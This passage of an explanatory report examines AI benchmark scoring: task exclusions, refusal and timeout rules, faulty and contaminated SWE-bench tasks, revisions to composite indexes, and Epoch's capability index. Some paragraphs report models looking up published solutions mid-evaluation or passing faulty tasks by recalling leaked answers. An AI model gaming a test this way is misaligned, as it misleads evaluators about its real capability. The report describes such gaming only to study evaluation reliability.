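| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, later models | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI left out 16 tasks that did not run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests needed network access or their software versions were incompatible. It also amended the test list for one remaining task. To estimate the effect of the exclusions, it looked at GPT-5 Mini's results on a public SWE-bench leaderboard. Without the 16 tasks, the model's score would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run on the leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, so they are not unusually hard as a group. The true effect is probably far below the 3.2-point maximum.

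OpenAI itself published a lower bound when it released GPT-4.1. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on 477 tasks, or 52.1% if the 23 missing tasks are counted as failures. It also lists the missing tasks, so anyone with another model's item-level data can calculate that model's score on the same 477 tasks, which is more useful than a range.

These exclusions applied to every model the evaluator tested, so they can't raise a model's score for failing in a particular way. The older procedure OpenAI used for models before o3-mini was riskier because it averaged only the attempts, out of five per task, that produced a code change. If none did, the task counted as a failure. A model with one correct change, one wrong change and three empty responses would score 50% on that task, despite solving it in only 20% of its attempts.

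From o3-mini onward, OpenAI used a different scaffold and averaged four attempts per task. It says errors do not significantly affect the results under this procedure. The SWE-bench Verified scores for o1 and o3 therefore differ in both denominator and scaffold.

### Refusals, time limits and looked-up answers

As with lost calls, the rules for refusals, time limits and looked-up solutions vary between evaluators and benchmarks.

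| What happened | Inspect | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Counts as 0 if the scorer detects the refusal | On AA-Omniscience, no credit for accuracy but no penalty for a wrong answer |
| The response was empty | Counts as 0 | No single rule; GDP.pdf counts missing attempts as 0 |
| The time ran out | No separate scoring rule | On FrontierCode 2.0, the scorer grades the work as it stands |
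| The connection failed | Excluded if the run continues without a successful retry | Up to 30 retries, then manual review; errors count as 0 on some benchmarks |
| The model looked up the solution | No separate scoring rule | On FrontierCode 2.0, a flagged attempt scores 0 |

In FrontierCode 2.0, models make changes to open-source software. A model that runs out of time still gets credit for a solution it had finished but not submitted. Similarly, when a model reaches the token limit on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI makes it submit its current work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, Artificial Analysis counts an attempt as a failure if the test suite takes too long to run. This protects the evaluator from code that never finishes running, but it can fail a correct solution that is slow to check.

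The rule for refusals matters most when comparing cautious models with less cautious ones. Scoring a refusal as zero is reasonable if the score is meant to show how often a user gets a correct answer, but it understates the model's knowledge if the model knew the answer and declined for safety reasons. Inspect has a separate label for refusals and empty responses, but UK AISI warns that Inspect's default method of averaging repeats converts this label to zero. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell refusals from wrong answers.

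Averaging can also hide exclusions. Suppose Inspect runs an item twice. The first response is correct, but the software can't read the judge model's verdict on the second. By default, Inspect gives the item an average of 1 and doesn't include it in the final count of unscored items. If the second response was wrong, the item should have scored 0.5. The record of each attempt still shows the missing verdict.

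The score depends on how evaluators count attempts in which the model looks up a solution. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It solves 60 by itself, fails 30 and finds the published solution for the other 10. Counting the 10 as failures gives 60%. Leaving them out gives 60/90, or 67%, which assumes the model would have solved those tasks at the same rate as the other 90. If nobody notices the lookups, they count as successes and the score is 70%.

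Giving flagged attempts a zero discourages developers from letting their models search for solutions, but an attempt that the scanner wrongly flags loses all its credit. Preventing these searches avoids this problem. Like Liu and Han, Epoch AI blocks network access during its SWE-bench Verified runs. It also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution.

Some evaluators also exclude attempts on which their judges disagree. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's support for a claim moves toward the user's apparent opinion. Two judge models rate the support in each response from 0 to 1, and the evaluators drop the response if the ratings differ by more than 0.2. This rule removed 11.5% of responses.

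Dropping unclear cases makes the remaining ratings more consistent. But a model can accommodate a user without openly agreeing by answering vaguely, and judges may be more likely to disagree about vague responses. The rule also applies to each model's responses separately, so two models' scores can come from different sets of prompts. Botas and colleagues checked the judges against human raters and a third judge model, which supports the ratings they kept. Publishing the share of responses dropped for each model would show whether some models had more dropped than others.

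### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified still contained faults after three developers had reviewed every task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination, which is the presence of test items or their solutions in training data.

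OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 | The tests need a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention |
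| Tests check for unrequested features | 18.8% | 26 | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | |

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. If all of them were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Scores have since passed that limit. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was in first place with 97.0% on the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. If Vals AI used all 500 tasks, the model failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty.

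Contamination is one possible explanation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A model can therefore pass a faulty task because it has seen the answer. Newer models may also be better at guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from leaderboard scores. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, and the order of the top models was uncertain even before then.

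The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, which were more likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. Tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not audit.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, 80 have sound tests, ten have tests that reject every submission, and ten have tests that accept every submission. A model that can solve 70% of each kind passes 56 of the tasks with sound tests, none of those that reject everything, and all ten of those that accept everything.

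| Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 66/100 (66.0%) |
| Without the ten strict tasks | 66/90 (73.3%) |
| Without either kind of faulty task | 56/80 (70.0%) |

Checking only the failures turns a score that is 4 points too low into one that is 3.3 points too high. An audit meant to correct a benchmark should therefore also check a sample of the tasks that models pass.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, models were passing some of the broken ones too.

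This audit did look for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. It also showed how much the result can depend on the reviewer. A process using AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classified 200 tasks as broken, and removing them would leave 531. Human engineers who reviewed the same candidates classified 249 as broken, which would leave 482. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the process using AI agents.

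Expert-written questions have similar flaws. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its mathematics benchmark. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says the update released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. Older FrontierMath scores therefore come from a substantially different test.

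### Smaller and harder versions

Benchmark maintainers also remove sound items for being saturated, meaning that leading models nearly always get them right. Three benchmarks that Artificial Analysis now uses have been corrected, pruned, or both.

| Benchmark | Earlier set | Current set | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 text-only questions | HLE-Diamond: 1,000 questions, 272 with images | Cleaned and refined questions, split equally between reasoning and knowledge |
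| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 questions | Version 1.1: 3,000 questions | Fewer saturated questions, no questions from the old public set, some new and corrected ones |
| CritPt v2, on research-level physics | 70 problems | Hard subset: 40 problems | Removed 30 problems that seven leading models always solved |

HLE-Diamond's corrections are well supported, since experts had disagreed with many of the original reference answers. But the revision also changed the mix of questions. A model that can't accept images gets only the text of the 272 image questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000 questions. If it answers 60% of the text-only questions correctly and none of the image questions, it scores 43.7%, compared with 60% on a text-only set of equal difficulty. The lower score accurately reflects its performance on the new test, but doesn't mean the model has become worse at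 text questions.

Artificial Analysis changed AA-Omniscience in several ways at once. It removed the 600 questions it had published from the first version, which future models might have seen in training. It also filtered out saturated questions, rewrote some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Removing easy or leaked questions tends to lower scores, while correcting wrong reference answers tends to raise them. Readers can't determine the size of each effect by comparing a model's old and new scores. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

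CritPt v2 is easier to analyse because its hard subset contains 40 of the original 70 problems, and no new ones. The 30 removed problems are those that seven leading models solved in all five attempts when the benchmark was launched. Here are three hypothetical models, with one attempt at each problem:

| Model | Removed problems solved | Other problems solved | Score on all 70 | Score on the hard subset |
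|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 30 | 20 of 40 | 71% | 50% |
| B | 30 of 30 | 24 of 40 | 77% | 60% |
| C | 15 of 30 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 50% |

Model A's score falls 21 points, though its answers are unchanged. The gap between A and B grows from 6 points to 10, but the larger gap is barely stronger evidence that B is better, because both models solved every removed problem. Suppose B solved ten problems that A failed, and A solved six that B failed. On all 70 problems, the gap is 5.7 points with a paired standard error of 5.7. On the subset, both grow by about the same factor, to a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 9.9.

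Models A and C have the same score on the hard subset, although C failed half of the removed problems. All seven models used for the selection solved those problems every time, so removing them doesn't lower these models' rankings. It does help any other model that would have failed some of them. The hard subset is suitable for comparing the strongest models, but it can make a weaker or more uneven model look closer to them than it is.

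The selection also involves some luck. If each of the seven models had a 98% chance of solving a certain problem in any attempt, there would be a 49% chance that all 35 attempts succeeded and the problem was dropped from the set. This matters little for the scores, since a problem that models nearly always solve adds about the same amount to each model's score. Choosing problems because of a few failed attempts, as in the early filtering of Humanity's Last Exam, can distort scores much more.

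Removing saturated items can still be worthwhile, because it gives scores more room to rise and saves money if the evaluator stops running those items. For CritPt, Artificial Analysis runs all 70 problems anyway and offers the full test as a separate evaluation. This makes the loss of comparability much less serious, because readers can compare a wide range of models on the 70-problem score and the leaders on the 40-problem score.

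Keeping broken items preserves a comparison that was partly wrong from the start. An evaluator that saved the old responses can regrade them after correcting a reference answer or a test, and can recalculate the old scores without any removed items. New or reworded questions require running the models again.

After OpenAI corrected a coding test called SWE-Lancer in July 2025, it updated all the results in its published report on o3 and o4-mini. But on an internal test based on its employees' code changes, it corrected the grading only from o3-mini onward and kept the old scores for GPT-4o and o1. It estimated that the correction might raise those scores by 1 to 5 points, so part of the apparent progress from those models to o3 could come from the correction.

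## 2026: composite indexes and their version history

When a benchmark's maintainers correct or shorten it, the change also affects any composite index that includes it. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks into one number, and the company documents the calculation well enough for readers to reproduce an index score almost exactly. It has revised the index nine times since releasing version 4.0 in January 2026, so a score means little without its version number.

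### The nine evaluations

In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories.

| Category | Evaluation | Items | Repeats | Scorer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 1 | Judge panels, then a fitted rating | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | Program that checks the final state of the apps | 5% |
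| | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | Judge model with a rubric | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | Tests, and a judge model with a rubric | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | Test suite | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | Test suite | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 5 | Grading server run by CritPt's authors | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | Judge model | 10% for accuracy, 5% for non-hallucination |
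| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | Judge model | 10% |

AA-Omniscience counts twice, once for accuracy and once for avoiding hallucinations (1 minus the hallucination rate).

Some scores in the average are stricter than others. GDP.pdf gives no credit for an attempt that misses even one criterion, while AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective completed, unless the model breaks a rule stated in the task. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA but completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the tasks. If the index used the stricter figure, Astra's total would be 1.3 points lower.

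### From an AA-Briefcase rating to index points

Eight of the nine evaluations produce a score between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase produces a rating, which needs more steps:

1. Each model attempts the 91 business tasks once and submits files such as spreadsheets and memos.
2. A judge marks each rubric check as passed or failed. A program then turns the rubric results into artificial matches between pairs of models, and the model with the better result wins.
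3. Other judges compare two models' submissions for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation.
4. Software fits ratings to all three sets of results and combines them into one rating. The scale puts GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1000.
5. Artificial Analysis freezes this rating when it adds the model to the index.
6. It subtracts 500 from the frozen rating and divides by 2,000. A result below 0 becomes 0, and one above 1 becomes 1.

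The fit uses Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for judges who sometimes prefer the worse submission. Suppose model A should win 76% of its comparisons with model B, which corresponds to a lead of 200 points, but the judge reverses one verdict in ten. A then wins 0.9 × 76% + 0.1 × 24%, or about 71%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would give A a lead of only about 150 points, but Crowd-BT recovers the 200-point lead. The rubric matches don't need this correction because a program decides them.

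The last step determines how much a lead in the ratings is worth. The predicted wins below use the basic rating formula.

| Rating | Predicted wins against GPT-5.5 (medium) | Converted score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 50% | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 1500 | 95% | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 2000 | 99.7% | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| 2500 | 99.98% | 1 | 15 |

A model that beats GPT-5.5 (medium) 95% of the time gets only half the available credit. The divisor of 2,000 therefore works like a second weight. With a divisor of 1,000, the same lead would count twice as much, although the table of evaluations would still list AA-Briefcase at 15%.

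Freezing the rating prevents a model's total from changing whenever new models join the comparisons. But the rating on AA-Briefcase's own leaderboard can keep changing, as Raschka notes in the documentation for an online gallery of model architectures. Outsiders who use the current rating may get a different total, though the difference is often small. For Mistral Large 4, Raschka calculated category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05. The official total was 26.0.

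### A worked total

Here is the full calculation for a hypothetical model with an AA-Briefcase rating of 1500:

| Component | Score | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 0.50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 0.60 | 5 | 3.0 |
| GDP.pdf | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 0.50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.60 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.40 | 15 | 6.0 |
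| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 0.55 | 10 | 5.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 0.70 | 5 | 3.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 49.0 |

With equal weights for the ten components, the same model would score 50.5.

Another 100 rating points on AA-Briefcase would add 100/2,000 × 15 = 0.75 to the total. Solving one more CritPt problem in all five attempts would add 10/40 = 0.25, the same as 25 more correct answers on HLE-Diamond. This is because the two tests have the same weight, but HLE-Diamond has 25 times as many items.

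This concentration also makes the total less certain. FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt together have 308 tasks and carry half of the weight. Applying Miller's formulas to the hypothetical model gives the total a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points, depending on how much the repeats reduce it. Nearly all of that error comes from those four tests. The estimate assumes that errors on different tests are independent, and it leaves out AA-Briefcase, which would add more error. By Wang's rule of thumb for similar models, a gap of one point between two leaders could easily be due to the choice of tasks.

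### From version 4.0 to 5.0.1

Version 4.0 (January 2026) introduced the four equally weighted categories. It added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt and dropped three older tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a shift in weight toward tasks for agents. Three larger updates had followed by October.

| Evaluation | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 (September) | 4.3 (September) | 5.0 (October) |
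|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 20% | 10% | 10% | |
| 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | 5% | | |
| AA-Briefcase | | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | | | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% (2.1) | 10% (2.1) | 10% (4.0) | 10% (4.0) |
| SciCode | 8% | 10% | 10% | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | | | | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | | | | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% (HLE-Diamond) |
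| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% (v2, hard subset) |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | | | |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | 5% | |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% | 15% (v1.1) |

No test from version 4.1 reached version 5.0 unchanged. In four months, Artificial Analysis had removed, replaced or revised all of them.

Artificial Analysis made these changes partly because leading models had saturated some of the tests and partly to make the index harder to game. It said in its announcement of version 4.2 that private, held-out test sets made up 40% of the weight, twice as much as in version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The figure rose to 45% in version 4.3.

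Harder tests lowered the total scores. The earlier figures below are for versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 and come from the June announcement, a July article by Artificial Analysis (2026) and the August announcement. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis's version 4.3 announcement.

| Model | June to August | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
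| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | −13 |

The order of the four models is the same, but their scores fell by different amounts, so subtracting a constant can't convert an old score into a new one. A reader who compared Claude Opus 5's August score with the 53 that GPT-6 Astra got in version 4.3 would wrongly conclude that Astra was the weaker model.

### New runs, new grades and new arithmetic

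The changes in the version log fall into five kinds, which require different amounts of work.

| Change | Examples | Work required | Comparison with older totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | AA-Briefcase in 4.2, Terminal-Bench 4.0 in 4.3, FrontierCode 2.0 in 5.0 | Run the models on the new tasks | Broken |
| New weights | GDPval-AA cut to 10% in 4.2, GDP.pdf cut to 5% in 5.0 | Recalculate from existing scores | Broken, but component scores allow a recalculation |
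| New graders | Judges for three tests in 4.1.1, comparison judges in 4.3.1 | Regrade saved responses | Shifted, usually by little |
| New rating anchors or fits | GDPval-AA in 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3.2 | Refit the saved judgments | Shifted, unless the conversion to index points changes to match |
| Corrected grading | SciCode and AA-LCR in 4.2, CritPt in 5.0.1 | Regrade saved responses | Older totals contain errors |

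New tasks cost the most to add, and some models may never get a new total. On 2 November, 87 of the models in Raschka's gallery had a page on Artificial Analysis' site, but only 15 had a total for version 5.0. Raschka keeps the version 4.3.2 totals in a separate field so that readers can still rank the models without a new one. Some of the official totals are estimates that Artificial Analysis shows until it has tested the model itself.

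Changing the weights in a composite index does not require new responses from the models. Anyone with the component scores can apply the old weights to a new model or the new weights to an old one, as long as both models have scores on the same tests.

The main grader change came in August, when GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3 235B on AA-LCR, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2026) chose the new judge for its agreement with human graders. Most models' total scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between some of the leading models at the time.

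The new judge may not account for all of that gain, because the same release also changed 𝜏³-Banking. It moved the test to newer task versions and corrected its grader, which had wrongly marked some attempts in which the model recovered from a problem. The three regraded tests had 30% of the weight, so their scores would have to rise by an average of 9 percentage points to produce the whole 2.7-point gain. 𝜏³-Banking had 14% of the weight, so its score would have to rise by 19 percentage points to produce the same gain alone.

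Artificial Analysis called this a patch release, even though it included new task versions. Its numbering is therefore less informative than Terminal-Bench's, where a change in the second or third number means evaluators can keep the old runs.

Artificial Analysis replaced some graders without issuing a new version number. During version 4.0, it had to replace the judges for AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA because the old judge models had been deprecated. A total labelled 4.0 could therefore include scores from either the old or the new judges, depending on its date. In September, version 4.3.1 brought newer models onto the panels that compare submissions but left AA-Briefcase's rubric panel unchanged, so AA-Briefcase now has six judges from two generations of models.

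A new anchor changes every rating without changing the order of the models. GDPval-AA's anchor was human experts at 1000 in June and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 by October. If Artificial Analysis raised AA-Briefcase's anchor by 100 points and kept its conversion formula, every model within the formula's limits would gain 0.75 index points with no improvement in performance.

A new fit can also change the gaps between models. Version 4.3.2 switched AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA to Crowd-BT. In the earlier example, the same switch widened a lead from 150 points to 200. If that example were on AA-Briefcase, the gap between A's and B's totals would grow by almost 0.4.

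Corrected grading makes scores more accurate, but it affects models unevenly. SciCode used to stop a model's program after 60 seconds and count it as a failure. Version 4.2 raised the limit to 300 seconds so that correct but slow programs could pass, which helps models that tend to write slow programs. The change required rerunning only the saved code, not the models.

AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, had errors in 16 of its 100 reference answers. The test counts for 5% of the total score, so the corrections could change a model's total by at most 0.8 points. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis adopted more reliable grading from the CritPt team and regraded every model on CritPt. By late November, its site listed version 5.0.2.

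### A scale that allows for harder tests

A weighted average falls when harder tests replace easy ones. The blogger datamager points out that the index's top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the best models had improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The SAT, a US university entrance exam, solved a similar problem long ago. It uses new questions every year, but its scores stay comparable because some questions of known difficulty link one exam to the next.

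The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea, called item response theory, to whole benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability, which is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope shows how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate this:

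| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The software estimates the tests' difficulties and the models' capabilities together, using scores from models run on more than one test. Suppose three tests all have a slope of 0.1, and model P scores 73% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. By the formula, P's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of test 1 and 10 points below that of test 2, so test 2 is 20 points harder than test 1.

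Model Q never took test 1, but it scores 73% on test 2. This puts Q 20 points above P and gives it an expected score of 95% on test 1. If Q scores 12% on a new test 3, that test's difficulty is 20 points above Q's capability.

Suppose an index drops test 1 and adds test 3. Q's plain average would fall from 84% (using its expected score on test 1) to about 43%. Its estimated capability would stay the same, because the fit attributes the low score to the new test's difficulty.

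Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports an ECI for 264 models, most of which have scores on only some of them. Real data never match the formula exactly, so the software looks for combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the scores reasonably well.

### Intervals and anchors

Many combinations fit about equally well, so the method produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean of those values and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. A 95% interval, which Arena uses, would be about a fifth wider for the same uncertainty.

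The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every plausible solution. These two models therefore have no interval, even though their benchmark scores are as uncertain as other models' scores. Each of the other intervals shows how uncertain a model's position is relative to these two.

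Any error in the distance between the anchors stretches or compresses the rest of the scale, with a larger effect on scores farther from the anchors. Because this error moves the scores of two recent models in the same direction, their intervals can overlap even when the data give good evidence about which ranks higher. Separate error bars can similarly hide a clear result in a paired comparison.

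Epoch AI refits everything when new data arrive, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed. Epoch AI may also choose new anchors. The number of benchmarks has grown from the 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* to 59. An ECI therefore needs a date, just as an Intelligence Index total needs a version.

Datamager's index, built from Artificial Analysis' data, freezes each model's rating instead. New tests don't change old ratings, but any mistake in a frozen rating remains and can affect the estimates for later models.

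### What the fit assumes

The most important assumption is that one capability explains a model's scores on every test, but a model can be stronger in one field than in others. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general ECI of 155 that does as well on mathematics tests as expected for an ECI of 160. It publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that specialised models may get a low general score.

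People still choose which benchmarks to include, even though the data determine how strongly each score affects the result. If most of the benchmarks tested coding, the estimate of general capability would mainly measure coding ability.

Scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. On ARC-AGI's curve, scores of 99% and 99.9% are 11 ECI points apart, although a few faulty items could account for the difference. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

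It first adjusts those scores for guessing and for known errors. A score of 75% on a test with four options becomes 67%, because guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, so a score of 30% there becomes 30/57, or 53%. This second adjustment assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem, but on SWE-bench Verified, models have passed many tasks that reviewers considered faulty.

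The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, but it applies the same estimate to every score on that benchmark, so an average of 16 runs counts no more than a single run.

When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest, because it wants to measure the most the model can do. The scores it uses for a model may therefore come from different settings on different benchmarks. Choosing the highest score also favours models that evaluators have tested in more ways, for the same reason that choosing the best of several private variants raises an Arena rating.

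Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they report scores whether good or bad, but they can't correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is.

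### One number and its units

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* emphasises that the index can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, and can track progress for longer than any one benchmark stays useful. Combining many benchmarks into a single number also limits the damage from one faulty scorer or leaked set of questions.

Artificial Analysis uses both methods. Its Intelligence Index, a weighted average, ranks current models, and its *AI Trends* uses a separate Progress Index, based on item response theory, for most of its charts of progress over time. Each method suits its purpose, because a weighted average is easy to recalculate and shows where each point came from, while a fitted scale handles changes in the tests better.

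One objection to the Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is that neither has a natural unit. A score of 49 on the Intelligence Index doesn't mean the model completed 49% of the tasks, because one component is a converted rating and others give partial credit. Epoch AI describes absolute ECI values as meaningless, but says that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

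Those two steps are equal only in the sense that, under the logistic formula, they multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The odds are the expected share of successes divided by the expected share of failures. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, every 7 ECI points double the odds, so the expected score goes from 33% to 50%, then to 67%, then to 80%. Another S-shaped curve could rank the models in almost the same order but space them differently, and nobody can measure capability directly to find out which spacing is right. A claim that progress has doubled in speed is therefore weaker if it rests on ECI points alone.

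One remedy is to tie the scale to something people can observe. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. This comparison gives the points a practical meaning as long as the relationship holds.

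The weights in an average are also a choice. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for particular fields, built from largely the same evaluations. AutomationBench-AA has 5% of the weight in the legal index and 35% in the strategy and operations index, which leaves out HLE-Diamond.

Suppose a second model matches the hypothetical model in the worked total, except that it scores 0.75 instead of 0.60 on AutomationBench-AA and 0.40 instead of 0.50 on HLE-Diamond. Its Intelligence Index score is 48.75, slightly below the first model's 49.0. With the strategy and operations weights, it would lead by more than 5 points, provided the same gap appears on the tasks that index uses.

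Two models with the same total can have different strengths. In version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (59.1% to 52.0%), while Fable 5.1 scored higher on AA-Briefcase and SciCode. Running the index cost an average of $3.26 per task with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

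## 2026: records that let a score be traced

Readers can recalculate an Intelligence Index total because Artificial Analysis publishes the component scores. Many single scores are published with much less information. For example, Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% and could not explain the gap without knowing the prompt and temperature Anthropic used.

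### Reported and measured scores

Gaps this large seem to be rare on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI later compared its own results with the published scores of eight leading models, one per developer:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
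| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores came from the developers.

None of the differences was statistically significant. By the same test, the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be significant, at more than three standard errors. That model isn't in the table because Epoch AI included only the best model it had tested from each developer.

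The test could also miss small differences. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points include uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions, which matters less here because the developers used the same questions. Epoch AI's scores are usually averages of many runs. If Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was too, a gap of 2.8 points would be hard to explain by chance. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, and across all seven the developers' scores were an average of 1.1 points higher. This is only weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher than Epoch AI's, because at least six of seven would differ in the same direction by chance about one time in eight.

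### The Every Eval Ever format

In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a research community that studies AI evaluation, launched a shared format and public database for results. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe its five blocks:

1. Source: who ran the test, how they are related to the model's developer, and whether the contributor copied the score from a publication or took it from an evaluation run.
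2. Model: a standardised name, and the hosting company or local software that ran the model.
3. Configuration: settings such as the temperature and the output limit.
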